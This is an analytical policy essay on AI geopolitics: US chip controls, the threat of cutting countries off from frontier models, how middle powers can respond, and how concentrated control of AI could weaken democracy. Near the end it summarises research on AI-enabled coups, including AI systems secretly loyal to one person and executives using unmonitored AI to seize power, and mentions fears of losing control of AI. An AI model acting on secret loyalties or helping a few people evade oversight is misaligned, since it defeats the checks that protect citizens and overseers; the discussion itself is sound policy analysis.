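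Trading away a security control also makes later controls less credible. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was now saying Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip. They concluded that the administration had misled Congress about the purpose of the controls, either when it imposed them in April or when it relaxed them. CSIS similarly warns in *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* that negotiating over controls in trade deals risks their long-term credibility.

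The deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are clearer examples of an exchange. Both countries agreed to invest in the United States, and Saudi Arabia also had to give the US government assurances before it could buy advanced chips. In March 2026, Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported that US officials were considering similar terms for the rest of the world. Under the draft rule, even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license. A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from its government, and US inspectors might visit installations of up to 200,000. For larger orders, the buyer's country might have to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees.

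According to Tom's Hardware, the investment requirement would have made the largest installations about twice as expensive. Investors would have owned a stake in an American data center, but the US government could have regulated the data center or shut it down. Saif Khan, a former official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that such broad licensing raised concerns that the government wanted bargaining power over allies rather than security. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Worldwide investment terms therefore remain a proposal, although the department had said it was discussing how to formalize the approach used in the Gulf.

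Malaysia gained little protection from US chip restrictions by changing its export rules, and governments that remember this will offer less in return for a promise of access. After the United States urged it to stop buyers from passing Nvidia chips on to China, Malaysia announced in July 2025 that anyone re-exporting such chips would need a permit and must give 30 days' notice, according to Asia Times. Sixteen months later, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia anyway.

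There is no documented case of a country changing a law, signing a treaty or giving up a resource in return for access to a frontier model. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, April 2026) said that the Trump administration had already tied American AI technology to unrelated trade demands, but that the danger of a provider switching off a country's models was still mostly theoretical. The June order caused an actual shutdown but did not lead to a trade between countries. The closest case is Anthropic's settlement with its own government, in which the company promised early access and compute for government testing and was allowed to sell its models again.

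The EU may be the first real test of whether access comes with demands. It joined the Pax Silica supply-chain agreement while it was still waiting for access to Mythos. Axios reports that the EU was also planning talks with Washington on frontier models, chip supplies and cybersecurity. A spokesman for the European Commission said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", which suggests that the Commission expects to be asked to change it.

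### Land, bases and other unrelated demands

Anton Leicht, the Carnegie Endowment fellow who wrote *Cut Off*, fears much larger demands. Reed (2026) interviewed him on 19 June, a week after the order against Anthropic. According to Reed's summary of the danger, a dominant AI power might want another country's land, a military base or a natural resource, and a country without economic leverage could do very little about it.

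A government could plausibly demand territory in return for access. In January 2026, President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, though he dropped the threat within days. No one has publicly made AI access part of such a demand. The threat of losing access would also have to be very strong, because most countries value their territory far more than a year's access to a model. A lease on a military base or a share in a mine is easier to give up, so either is a more plausible demand.

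Large demands are easier to enforce when a government combines the threat of cutting off a frontier model with another threat, such as a tariff. Suppose a country values a mine at 60 units. It would concede up to 27 units to keep the model and up to 40 to avoid the tariff. It would refuse to give up the mine under either threat alone, but would give it up to avoid both, since it would concede up to 67.

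Leicht also describes pressure in the opposite direction, which he calls horizontal escalation. If a group of countries tried to build their own frontier model, the United States could respond with tariffs, or by sharing less intelligence with Europe during the war in Ukraine. Countries that rely on the United States for defence could then be unable to reduce their dependence on it for AI.

The warning applies mainly to a future in which a short lead has large effects. Leicht accepts that if American researchers discover a new material a few months before Europeans do, and a factory takes 24 months to produce anything with it, the delay may hardly matter. But if AI also speeds up manufacturing, the leader could patent discoveries first, build better products and use the resulting data to improve the next ones, adding to its advantage with each round.

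### The case for using the lead deliberately

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for using such a lead on purpose in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He calls the plan an "entente", an old diplomatic word for an understanding between allied states, and credits it to a then forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. It is a proposal, and no government has adopted it as a whole. The reasoning has five steps:

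1. AI will not favour democracy by itself. It makes propaganda and surveillance more effective, and autocrats depend on both.
2. Democracies therefore need the upper hand when very powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms on which it enters the world.
3. A coalition of democracies can get ahead, if only for a while, by securing its supply chain, building bigger models quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.
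4. The coalition can use its lead to become militarily superior. It can also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries that support its efforts to promote democracy.
5. As more countries join, its adversaries become isolated until they do better by taking the same offer and giving up the competition.

Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. He thinks the temporary lead could become a lasting one if all goes well. He calls this an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

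The plan is attractive if someone will have this power anyway, because democracies that declined to use it would leave autocracies to set the terms. A poor country might also gain a great deal if, as Amodei expects, powerful AI cures diseases and speeds up development. But once its hospitals and ministries relied on the coalition's AI, the coalition could threaten to withdraw access.

The fifth step is the weakest because isolation requires the coalition to be the only good source of AI. China publishes models that are months behind the best American ones, and any country can download them. A government that doesn't want to promote democracy could use those instead.

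### Objections to the entente

The plan assumes that the leading democracies will stay democratic. Amodei hopes for a lasting advantage, but American voters choose a president every four years, and each one would inherit control of the coalition's chips and models. In describing the entente, Amodei does not explain who would decide whether a member still counted as a democracy, or what the others could do if the strongest member stopped being one. The Lowy Institute commentary objects even to a well-meaning leader, because every other country's sovereignty would depend on the leader's goodwill.

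Coercion can also drive away countries the coalition needs, because one badly explained refusal can make its offer less valuable to every other country. MacCarthy argues that the June shutdown made it harder for the United States to persuade others to give up Chinese models, since access to American models might end overnight without explanation. An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't".

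In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues against a race between the West and China to build AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. If the West tries to win, he says, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because he expects companies to build this AI before anyone knows how to control it. If so, both sides would lose as soon as either one finished, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser.

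Tegmark and Amodei agree that people could lose control of such systems, but differ over how likely this is. One commenter on Tegmark's essay said the disagreement also depends on whether loss of control is more likely than permanent dictatorship. Suppose the two outcomes are equally bad, and racing lowers the chance of dictatorship by 10 percentage points. Racing is then worth it only if it raises the chance of losing control by less than 10 points. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either effect.

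Tegmark would instead let companies build any AI tool that meets national safety standards, but would hold back human-level AI until its developers can show that they can control it. This plan also relies on pressure from the strongest countries. Tegmark expects that once the United States and China have adopted such standards, they will work together on "strong-arming the rest of the world" into following.

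### How Amodei's position has developed

Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He focuses much more than before on what democracies might do with the power he wants them to have. He ranks the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize or keep power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first but democracies with strong AI second, ahead of undemocratic countries with large data centers and of AI companies, including his own.

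Amodei worries about democracies because AI needs few people to operate it. A government that wants to turn its army or intelligence services on its own citizens normally needs many people in those services to cooperate, and AI could remove that check. He adds that such safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He would therefore let democracies use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He completely rules out mass propaganda and mass surveillance of their own citizens, and urges great caution with fully autonomous weapons. A month later, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand that it drop its limits on surveillance and lethal weapons.

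Amodei still wants a coalition of democracies to have the strongest AI, which he thinks could let it contain autocracies and limit their worst abuses. He still opposes selling chips to China, because he expects the next few years to decide who leads. But the five defences he lists in 2026 do not include the offer to share AI's benefits with supportive countries, which was central to the 2024 plan. Instead, he proposes making the worst abuses an international taboo and treating some of them as crimes against humanity.

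His position also benefits his company, because keeping chips from China holds back Anthropic's competitors. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. This commercial interest does not make the argument about autocracies wrong, but it is a reason to examine the claim that democracies must build bigger models quickly.

### Gaining influence by supplying widely

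A country can also gain influence by selling its AI to as many others as possible. On 23 July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" American AI packages, which include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The programme launched that October, and one aim, according to the law firm Baker Botts, was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. In April 2026, the International Trade Administration reported that William Kimmitt, the official in charge of trade promotion, hoped the programme would help build the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values".

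Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June. On 16 November the department chose 33 groups of companies and renamed the programme American SI Exports, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". US diplomats will offer foreign buyers a menu of the packages, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The chosen groups get faster export reviews, diplomatic support and priority referrals for government financing. They do not get a contract, so it is too early to know how much they will sell (IANS, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026). Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering every layer.

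The programme may change little if it only supports deals that companies would pursue without help, which Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends concentrating money on "swing markets", which are strategically important countries where private companies may invest too little.

Supporters of wide supply often say openly that it creates dependence. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that switching costs rise over time, and that the rules built into the first system tend to last long after people forget the contract. Lutnick applied the idea even to China when he defended the H20 sales. He said the United States should stay one step ahead of what China can make and sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology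 stack", according to Fortune (2025).

Lutnick and Amodei disagree most clearly about China. Lutnick expects Chinese developers who build on American chips to keep needing them, while Amodei expects them to use the chips to catch up before China can make enough of its own. Both could happen, because a developer can depend on Nvidia and still train a model that competes with OpenAI's. Selling chips gives the United States leverage over China only if it is later willing to stop selling, and by then Chinese developers will already have gotten much of the benefit of the chips they bought.

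A full package could give the United States leverage over other countries that a model alone does not. A ministry that buys Salesforce's package also gets its cloud system, data management tools and platform for AI agents, which can run on models from several developers. The ministry could replace the model quickly but would need much longer to replace everything built around it.

In the earlier example, country B loses 133 a year without provider A's AI. If B can move to another provider in three months, it loses about 33 when A cuts it off. If B also has to rebuild its data systems and agents, and the move takes eighteen months, it loses about 200. With a 50 per cent chance that A carries out its threat, the most B should concede is about 17 in the first case and 100 in the second.

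Even if a president signs the agreements only to promote exports, a successor could use the resulting dependence to make demands.

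## How countries at risk of exclusion can respond

A country that relies on American AI can prepare for such demands. Most of the published advice is for middle powers, countries with significant economic or diplomatic influence that do not produce the strongest models. How well each measure works depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models stay ahead of the alternatives.

### Four possible worlds

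In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment combined the speed of progress and the frontier premium into a matrix of four worlds: Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

In the Chokepoint World scenario, progress is fast and the premium on the best models is large. More compute brings dramatic gains, developers learn to block distillation, and American chip controls keep China behind. National security agencies then press for limits on who may use the best systems. Allied governments might keep some access for their own agencies, but the public would have very little. The United States gains most, along with any country that supplies something the United States can't do without. For some middle powers, the best strategy may be to become such a supplier.

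If the premium is small, exclusion does little harm however fast AI progresses, and the countries that gain are the ones that use AI well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete in using AI and even lead. Fast progress makes this harder, since firms have less time to reorganise before foreign competitors overtake them. If the premium is large but progress is slow, exclusion does harm, but countries have time to negotiate terms or build substitutes.

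Open-weight models are now about six months behind the frontier, and nobody knows whether that gap will grow. The Carnegie article therefore recommends measures that help in several of the four scenarios. The most expensive of the main options costs at least a thousand times as much as the cheapest.

| Response | Cost to the country | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten to withhold chipmaking supplies | Lost exports and possible US retaliation | Years to build the position | Hurts the other side slowly |
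| Host data centers in return for access | Land, power and often tax breaks | About 2 to 3.5 years | A promise from a company does not bind its government |
| Run open-weight models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Short, if chips are available | The model is behind the frontier |
| Train a frontier model with other countries | About $500 billion over four years | About two years at best | Members may defect, and the project needs American chips |
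| Align with one producer state | Limits on dealings with the other | As long as the negotiations take | The producer state can change its policy |

### Withholding something in return

Some middle powers have a chokepoint of their own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Taiwan makes almost all the leading AI chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory those chips need.

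In the earlier example, provider A loses 10 a year if it refuses country B access, while B loses 133. If B could respond by withholding supplies worth 150 a year to A's country, refusing access would cost A and its country a total of 160 a year, so A's threat to refuse would be much less credible.

B's refusal would take effect more slowly than the American one. B's banks would lose the model within an hour, but American data centers would keep running on the chips they already had. B might suffer for a year before its own refusal did much damage. Withholding servicing for ASML's machines would work faster, because they need it regularly, but many of the machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so those countries would be hurt first.

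Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, considers such chokepoints of limited use under normal conditions. He thinks they could do more if a whole coalition used them for the modest purpose of keeping American chips on sale to its members. The chip designer Nvidia depends on the same supplies and has influence in Washington, so it might argue the coalition's case. Leicht still calls this a highly risky bet, because the coalition would be using its best bargaining asset on a single demand.

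Countries can also gain leverage by doing the work that turns a discovery into a finished product. In his interview with Reed, Leicht points out that if AI finds a cure for a disease, someone still has to test the drug and build the plant that makes it. European countries, Japan and South Korea are good at such work. An American government that cut them off from AI might delay products that Americans want. This protection is slow to build and works best for countries that already have strong industries.

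### Data centers in return for access

In a compute-for-access deal, a country offers an AI company a site, electricity and quick permits for a data center. In return, the company promises access to its models on the same terms as its American commercial customers. Forethought considers this a good bargain for both sides, because having computers abroad also strengthens the company's position against its own government.

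The offer is attractive only if the country can build quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. In the United States, such a project is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. Each year of delay reduces that value by about $550 million, more than the $441 million that would be lost if the price of electricity doubled.

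The typical time from project approval to running chips is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that 18 to 24 months is a realistic benchmark for a big data center. If delay costs as much in Germany as in the United States, Germany's extra 18 months reduce the value of a site there by more than $800 million. Germany would therefore gain more from faster grid connections than from subsidies. The estimates are rough, leave out the planning before construction, and do not allow for the war with Iran, which could slow building in the Emirates by months.

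A larger weakness is that a company can't guarantee access that its government may forbid. The June order barred foreigners anywhere in the world from using two Anthropic models, so a local data center would not have kept them available. Only the US government can give a guarantee that covers this danger.

The host's one strong countermeasure is to cut the site's power. A new 100-megawatt site can earn nearly $200 million a month, so the company would start losing money immediately. But it could serve its other customers from elsewhere, and foreign investors would no longer trust the host. The host would also be left with idle chips and no model to run on them, unless it had stored an open one.

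The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the whole approach, arguing in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that tying Europe's industry to American AI laboratories would lead to further capture. Her objection is strongest against deals in which a country gives subsidies and its manufacturers' data in return for only a company's promise. It is weaker where a country would have bought the same American models anyway, since it then gets some jobs and bargaining power in return for a dependence it already has.

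### Running open-weight models at home

Woodward and Rogoyski use the term inference sovereignty for a country's ability to run models on computers it controls. They put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical infrastructure. Adapting an open model to a national language costs a few million more.

The largest open models need a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, 64 chips cost about $2 million to $3 million, and a country with $100 million could run about 30 to 50 copies of Kimi K3. That may be enough for ministries, hospitals and power companies, but not for a whole economy.

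If country B in the earlier example has not prepared for a refusal, its people will be left with small, old models that do 60 per cent less useful work, and B will lose 307 a year. If it has prepared to run the best open-weight model, which does 30 per cent less, it will lose 133 a year. With a 50 per cent chance of refusal, the most B should concede falls from about 153 to 66. Preparation more than halves the controller's leverage in this case, but B can't reduce it further without a better model.

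Access to future open models is less secure than access to models a country has already stored. China's draft export controls would allow its government to stop new releases. The United States might also restrict the use of Chinese models, and in July 2026 reports of such plans alarmed much of its technology industry. A group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to the administration in protest. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others said in a statement that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use. The leading closed-model developers did not sign it at first. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that if Washington began to decide which open models its allies could use, those allies would depend on it for their fallback as well. They therefore advise governments to keep copies of the weights rather than rely on a hosting service.

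### A shared frontier model

A country could avoid depending on others' models by training its own frontier model, but Woodward and Rogoyski think this is out of reach for nearly every state. A single large training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and a one-gigawatt data center costs almost $40 billion. Researchers with the necessary experience are scarce, and the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies every year. Because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly, a determined state can always build a model as good as last year's best, but the leaders will have better ones by then.

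Britain has strong research and a national supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI, which draws about 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, yet it still depends on American chips.

A group of countries could afford more than any of them could alone. In June 2026, days after the order against Anthropic, Leicht estimated that a coalition of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model.

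| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, installed in data centers | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep voters' support | $80 billion |
| Staff, including researchers hired from American laboratories | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting compute until the data centers open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
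| Use of foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

Leicht says his chip and data center figures might be off by a lot but should be the right order of magnitude. He expects the total to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. If all went well, the project might have a frontier model within about two years of starting.

Leicht thinks the most likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia, because Britain, Japan and South Korea depend too much on American security guarantees to join reliably. The three likely founders produce roughly $25 trillion a year between them, so the project would cost about 0.5 per cent of their annual output. If AI made up 10 per cent of that output, exclusion would cost them about 3.4 per cent of output a year with a fallback six months behind the frontier. A project that was certain to succeed would then be worth its annual cost if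 the chance of exclusion was above about 15 per cent. With a one-in-three chance of success, the chance of exclusion would have to be above 44 per cent. If AI made up 2 per cent of output, a project with a one-in-three chance of success would not be worth its cost even if exclusion were certain.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, they argue that training is a fixed cost, so countries that share it can train models none could afford alone. Europe has public supercomputers and plans five gigafactories with at least 100,000 AI chips each. They also find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. With enough money and an inspiring purpose, those countries might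 persuade many of the researchers who left to return.

Both figures make a coalition's prospects look better than they are. Five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would have about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's estimate. By June 2026, more than a year after the European Commission announced them, nobody had started building them, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The count of researchers includes people who were born in France or India but have worked in California for years. A coalition might try to recruit the researchers counted, but there is no way to tell from the count who would come, and citations are a poor guide to who can run a huge training project.

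By the memo's own account, its plan also depends on continued access to American chips. Leicht adds that the project would need American coding agents at first, because they now do much of the work in a frontier laboratory. The United States could withhold both, and could also offer one member a generous private deal to leave.

The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney argues that Australia should not try to build a frontier model. France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have all spent heavily on AI without producing a model as good as the leading American or Chinese ones. The centre wants Australia to invest instead in critical minerals, data centers and specialised data, and to press Washington to give trusted allies priority access. This is a strong case against a national project but a weaker one against a coalition, since the countries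 the centre lists mostly worked separately. Priority access would still depend on American goodwill, and Australia had already waited two months for Mythos Preview.

Leicht and the Oxford memo disagree most about the value of partial success. The memo says the investment would train people, produce useful data and strengthen local companies even if the model fell short. Leicht replies that a model some months behind does not solve the problem. Importing the best American models is cheaper as long as the United States sells them. If it stops, countries trying to catch up can no longer study those models and will fall further behind.

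However, in a middle case, some countries lose access while the gap stays at about six months. A second-best model is then valuable, but China's developers already publish one for free, so a coalition's model would be most useful if China stopped. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* makes a similar suggestion, that European allies keep a company such as the French developer Mistral as a joint fallback.

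Leicht doesn't expect any government to pay for the full project. Replying on Substack in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises his essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. The cheaper measures address that worry better than a small version of the full project would.

### Alignment and the layered strategy

A middle power can also choose one producer state and accept its terms. Chatham House sees stability and speed as the advantages, since the country gets advanced technology without having to develop it. But the country has few options if the stronger partner's priorities change. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in exchange for a huge AI campus.

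Aligning with the country that controls the model is therefore like making a concession in advance. If it reduced country B's chance of losing the model from 50 to 30 per cent, it would be worth at most 27 a year to B, and less if B also lost Chinese trade. The June order at first made no exceptions for allies, which is a reason to expect the reduction to be small.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a combination of measures because no single one is enough:

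1. Negotiate guarantees with producer states, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exceptions for allies.
2. Run models for sensitive work on computers under national control.
3. Keep an open-weight model ready, and regularly practise switching to it.
4. Share computing centres with neighbouring countries.
5. Train people who can test, adapt and operate AI systems.
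6. Maintain basic computer security, since most attacks still exploit old software and weak passwords.

They also want important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states. This conflicts with aligning closely with one producer state. A hospital that uses one American and one Chinese model has some protection if either government restricts access, but its own government may have promised Washington to keep Chinese technology out. Using two American suppliers would protect the hospital if one company cut it off, but not if a US government order covered both.

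These measures address different dangers, which Leicht distinguishes in *Import Imperatives*. A supplier may overcharge, ration its service when chips are scarce, or cut a country off. Competition between suppliers deals with high prices, and contracts with data centers in several countries reduce the harm from rationing. A country needs its own computers and a fallback model only to guard against a complete cut-off, and it can limit that expense to work that must not stop.

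### Whether customers moved after the June order

Governments reacted quickly to the June 2026 order. Woodward and Rogoyski report that President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, called the controls "teething problems" but said the country should "build some agency" in AI. Britain was reportedly lobbying for a list of approved countries, and leaders discussed access on the sidelines of the G7 summit.

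The order gave other suppliers an opportunity, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then one of the strongest open-weight models, in the same month. The release is not evidence that exclusion created a new competitor, because Z.ai must have begun training the model well before the order.

There is little sign that customers left in large numbers. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, immediately after the shutdown. That figure doesn't separate foreign customers from American ones, and it wouldn't reveal whether companies kept Claude but added a second supplier. Chinese models were gaining users on OpenRouter, but that trend began in 2024 and low prices can explain much of it. In a survey of start-up founders cited in the July letter to the administration, nearly half of the companies that responded ran most of their work on open-weight models. They mostly used American hosts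 or their own hardware, so the survey doesn't show that customers were leaving American suppliers.

Customers had good reasons to stay, because the order was short-lived and they could use other American models. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a long exclusion. Europe's decision to build Galileo suggests that governments may spend money on alternatives long after a threat has passed, while most businesses wait until they lose something.

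### Which countries remain exposed

These responses protect a country well if a single company cuts off its access. If the US government orders all American developers to cut it off, a second American provider won't help, and the country can rely only on its open-weight model and whatever it can threaten to withhold in return.

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have the most leverage because they could withhold chips or the equipment and materials used to make them. But they also rely on the United States for defence, and it could respond by threatening to reduce that support. Countries with plenty of power and quick permits, such as the United Arab Emirates, can make themselves useful by hosting data centres. Large European economies can pay for their own computers and a share of a joint project, so they could endure exclusion for some time while AI accounts for a small share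 of economic output.

Poor countries with few chips and no important place in the supply chain remain the easiest to coerce. They may be unable to run even a free model for more than a few offices, and a shared computing centre would make them dependent on whichever neighbour hosts it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve real choice if they act together, but coalitions have reason to favour members that contribute money, chips or energy.

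Cyber defence is a weak point even for richer countries. A country can do routine security work with an older open model, but criminals can use the same model without safeguards, and some will find ways to misuse better ones. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals locked its government's computers and demanded a ransom. If a similar country lost access to the best defensive models during such an attack, it would have to decide within days whether to accept the terms of whoever controls them, long before it could build an alternative.

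## Whether control of the strongest models threatens liberal democracy

A government that accepts a controller's terms during a cyberattack loses control of one decision, but the country remains a liberal democracy because citizens can still criticise the government, take it to court and vote it out. The larger claim, in the argument's last two premises, is that controllers can turn their advantage into political power and that existing democratic checks do not reliably contain that power.

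### What a democracy could lose

Control of AI could weaken five protections, each in a different way.

| Protection | What it does | How control of AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Let voters remove their leaders | One side campaigns with far better tools, or the winners no longer control important decisions |
| Individual rights | Protect critics from punishment | Officials can watch and investigate many more people |
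| Independent courts | Stop illegal orders | An order does its damage before a judge rules |
| A free press | Informs voters about what leaders do | Journalists and readers rely on AI from the people they scrutinise |
| The need for many people's cooperation | Lets soldiers, officials and taxpayers refuse | AI does their work |

A state needs people to work, pay taxes, fight and run its offices, and even tax collection depends on most people paying willingly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. Its influence is easy to overlook because every modern state has depended on its people in this way. Constitutions guarantee elections, rights, courts and a free press, but they do not guarantee that rulers will need many people's help.

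In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of an expert panel on European AI governance, 55 per cent of respondents named concentrated power as a risk to democratic societies, while 46 per cent named disinformation. The survey measures only concern, and power could become concentrated in several ways that would require very different kinds of AI.

| Route to political power | Who gains | AI it requires | Evidence by December 2026 |
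|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers stop needing citizens | Rulers and the owners of AI | AI that does most paid work, including that of soldiers and officials | Oil states show the incentive, but no state lives on AI revenue |
| A small group has exclusive access | Company leaders, heads of government or officers | AI far better than experts at strategy, persuasion and hacking | Short leads in hacking, but no attempt to seize power |
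| Wealth buys influence | Owners of AI companies | Today's AI, if sales keep growing | Wealth already buys influence, but AI's share of that is hard to isolate |
| An executive rewards allies and punishes critics | Heads of government | Today's AI, if critics need it | The US government has punished a developer and helped choose users, but no critic is known to have lost a model |

### Rulers who no longer need their citizens

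Drago and Laine's *Intelligence Curse* starts from two practical reasons why powerful organisations look after people. People bring in money, usually through taxes or profits, and they can help or harm a ruler's hold on power. A state funded by its citizens' taxes gains from good schools and fair courts because these make people more productive, while a state funded by oil, which political scientists call a rentier state, gains much less from them. Resource-rich countries also tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse.

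Drago and Laine expect AI to create the same incentives on a larger scale. Combined with Kulveit and colleagues' account of what states need from people, the reasoning has five steps:

1. AI does most of the work from which people now earn a living.
2. Governments raise most of their money from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and little from workers.
3. AI also does the work of soldiers, police and officials.
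4. Rulers then lose little by ignoring citizens, who can no longer strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders.
5. Citizens fail to prevent this while they still have influence.

Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a rise in the corporate share towards those oil levels as an early sign of the curse.

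Norway is also the best counterexample to Drago and Laine's argument, because it has a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. They themselves cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states with fairly strong democracies did not. The countries that lead in AI and the rich countries that buy it are mostly established democracies, so Norway may be a better guide to their future than Saudi Arabia.

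Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway was when it found oil. They add that oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. A stronger reply is that Norway never reached the third step, because its government still gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from other sources and still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and fight. Norway's experience shows that a democracy can survive a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work, but no country has yet shown that one can survive when its government hardly needs its citizens.

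Autocracies with oil have also treated their people very differently from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. By 2010 Oman had reduced child deaths to 9 per 1,000 births, while Equatorial Guinea had 109 infant deaths per 1,000. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in Oman and other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. Rulers who don't need their people's taxes may still fear a revolt, but Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove most of that fear.

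Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat the public as onlookers. Jedlička argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback that worsens the problem but leaves out resistance that would slow it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters won limits on AI after a strike in 2023. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. The European Union's strong labour protections might also soften a shock that hits Americans hard.

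Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and states to use AI to predict and stop unrest. The two sides disagree mainly about timing. A strike works while employers still need the strikers, so people have the most influence before automation has gone far. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that governments should start taxing AI use before they lose the incentive to serve citizens. The slow adoption of AI would help by giving people time to organise while their work still matters.

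Automation on this scale would threaten democracy even if a hundred companies sold equally good models, because rulers could use any of those models to replace their citizens. Control by a few companies makes the problem worse. If three companies supplied most of a government's revenue and did most of its work, ministers would have strong reasons to please them, because the companies could threaten both the government's budget and its services.

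Little of this has happened yet. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but agreed in January 2026 that it was probably not displacing jobs yet. The Federal Reserve economists' review later that year also found only small and mixed effects on employment. The oil states are good evidence that rulers respond to where their money comes from, but it is still a forecast that AI will provide most of that money.

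### A small group with exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a small group could take over a country. It distinguishes the danger of exclusive access to powerful AI from the danger of AI systems that are loyal to one person, openly or in secret. Such loyalty matters most once armies and ministries have handed much of their work to AI. Exclusive access could matter even if all soldiers and officials are human, because it gives a few people much better advice, propaganda and hacking tools than anyone who might stop them has.

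The exclusive-access argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes much better than top human experts at strategy, persuasion and cyber operations, and one project can run millions of copies of it.
2. One or a few projects get such AI well before anyone else.
3. Within those projects, a few executives or officials can use it without limits or monitoring.
4. They use it to take power before others notice or catch up.

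Forethought argues that if everyone had such AI, groups could still keep each other in check. The danger therefore comes from the gap between what the small group can use and what everyone else can. That gap could grow if training costs drive most developers out, or if a government merges the leading projects in the name of national security. Faster progress also widens the gap that a given lead in time produces. If the useful work a frontier model can do doubles every year, a project six months ahead has a model that can do about 1.4 times as much as its rival's. If automated research made it double every month, the same lead would mean 64 times as much.

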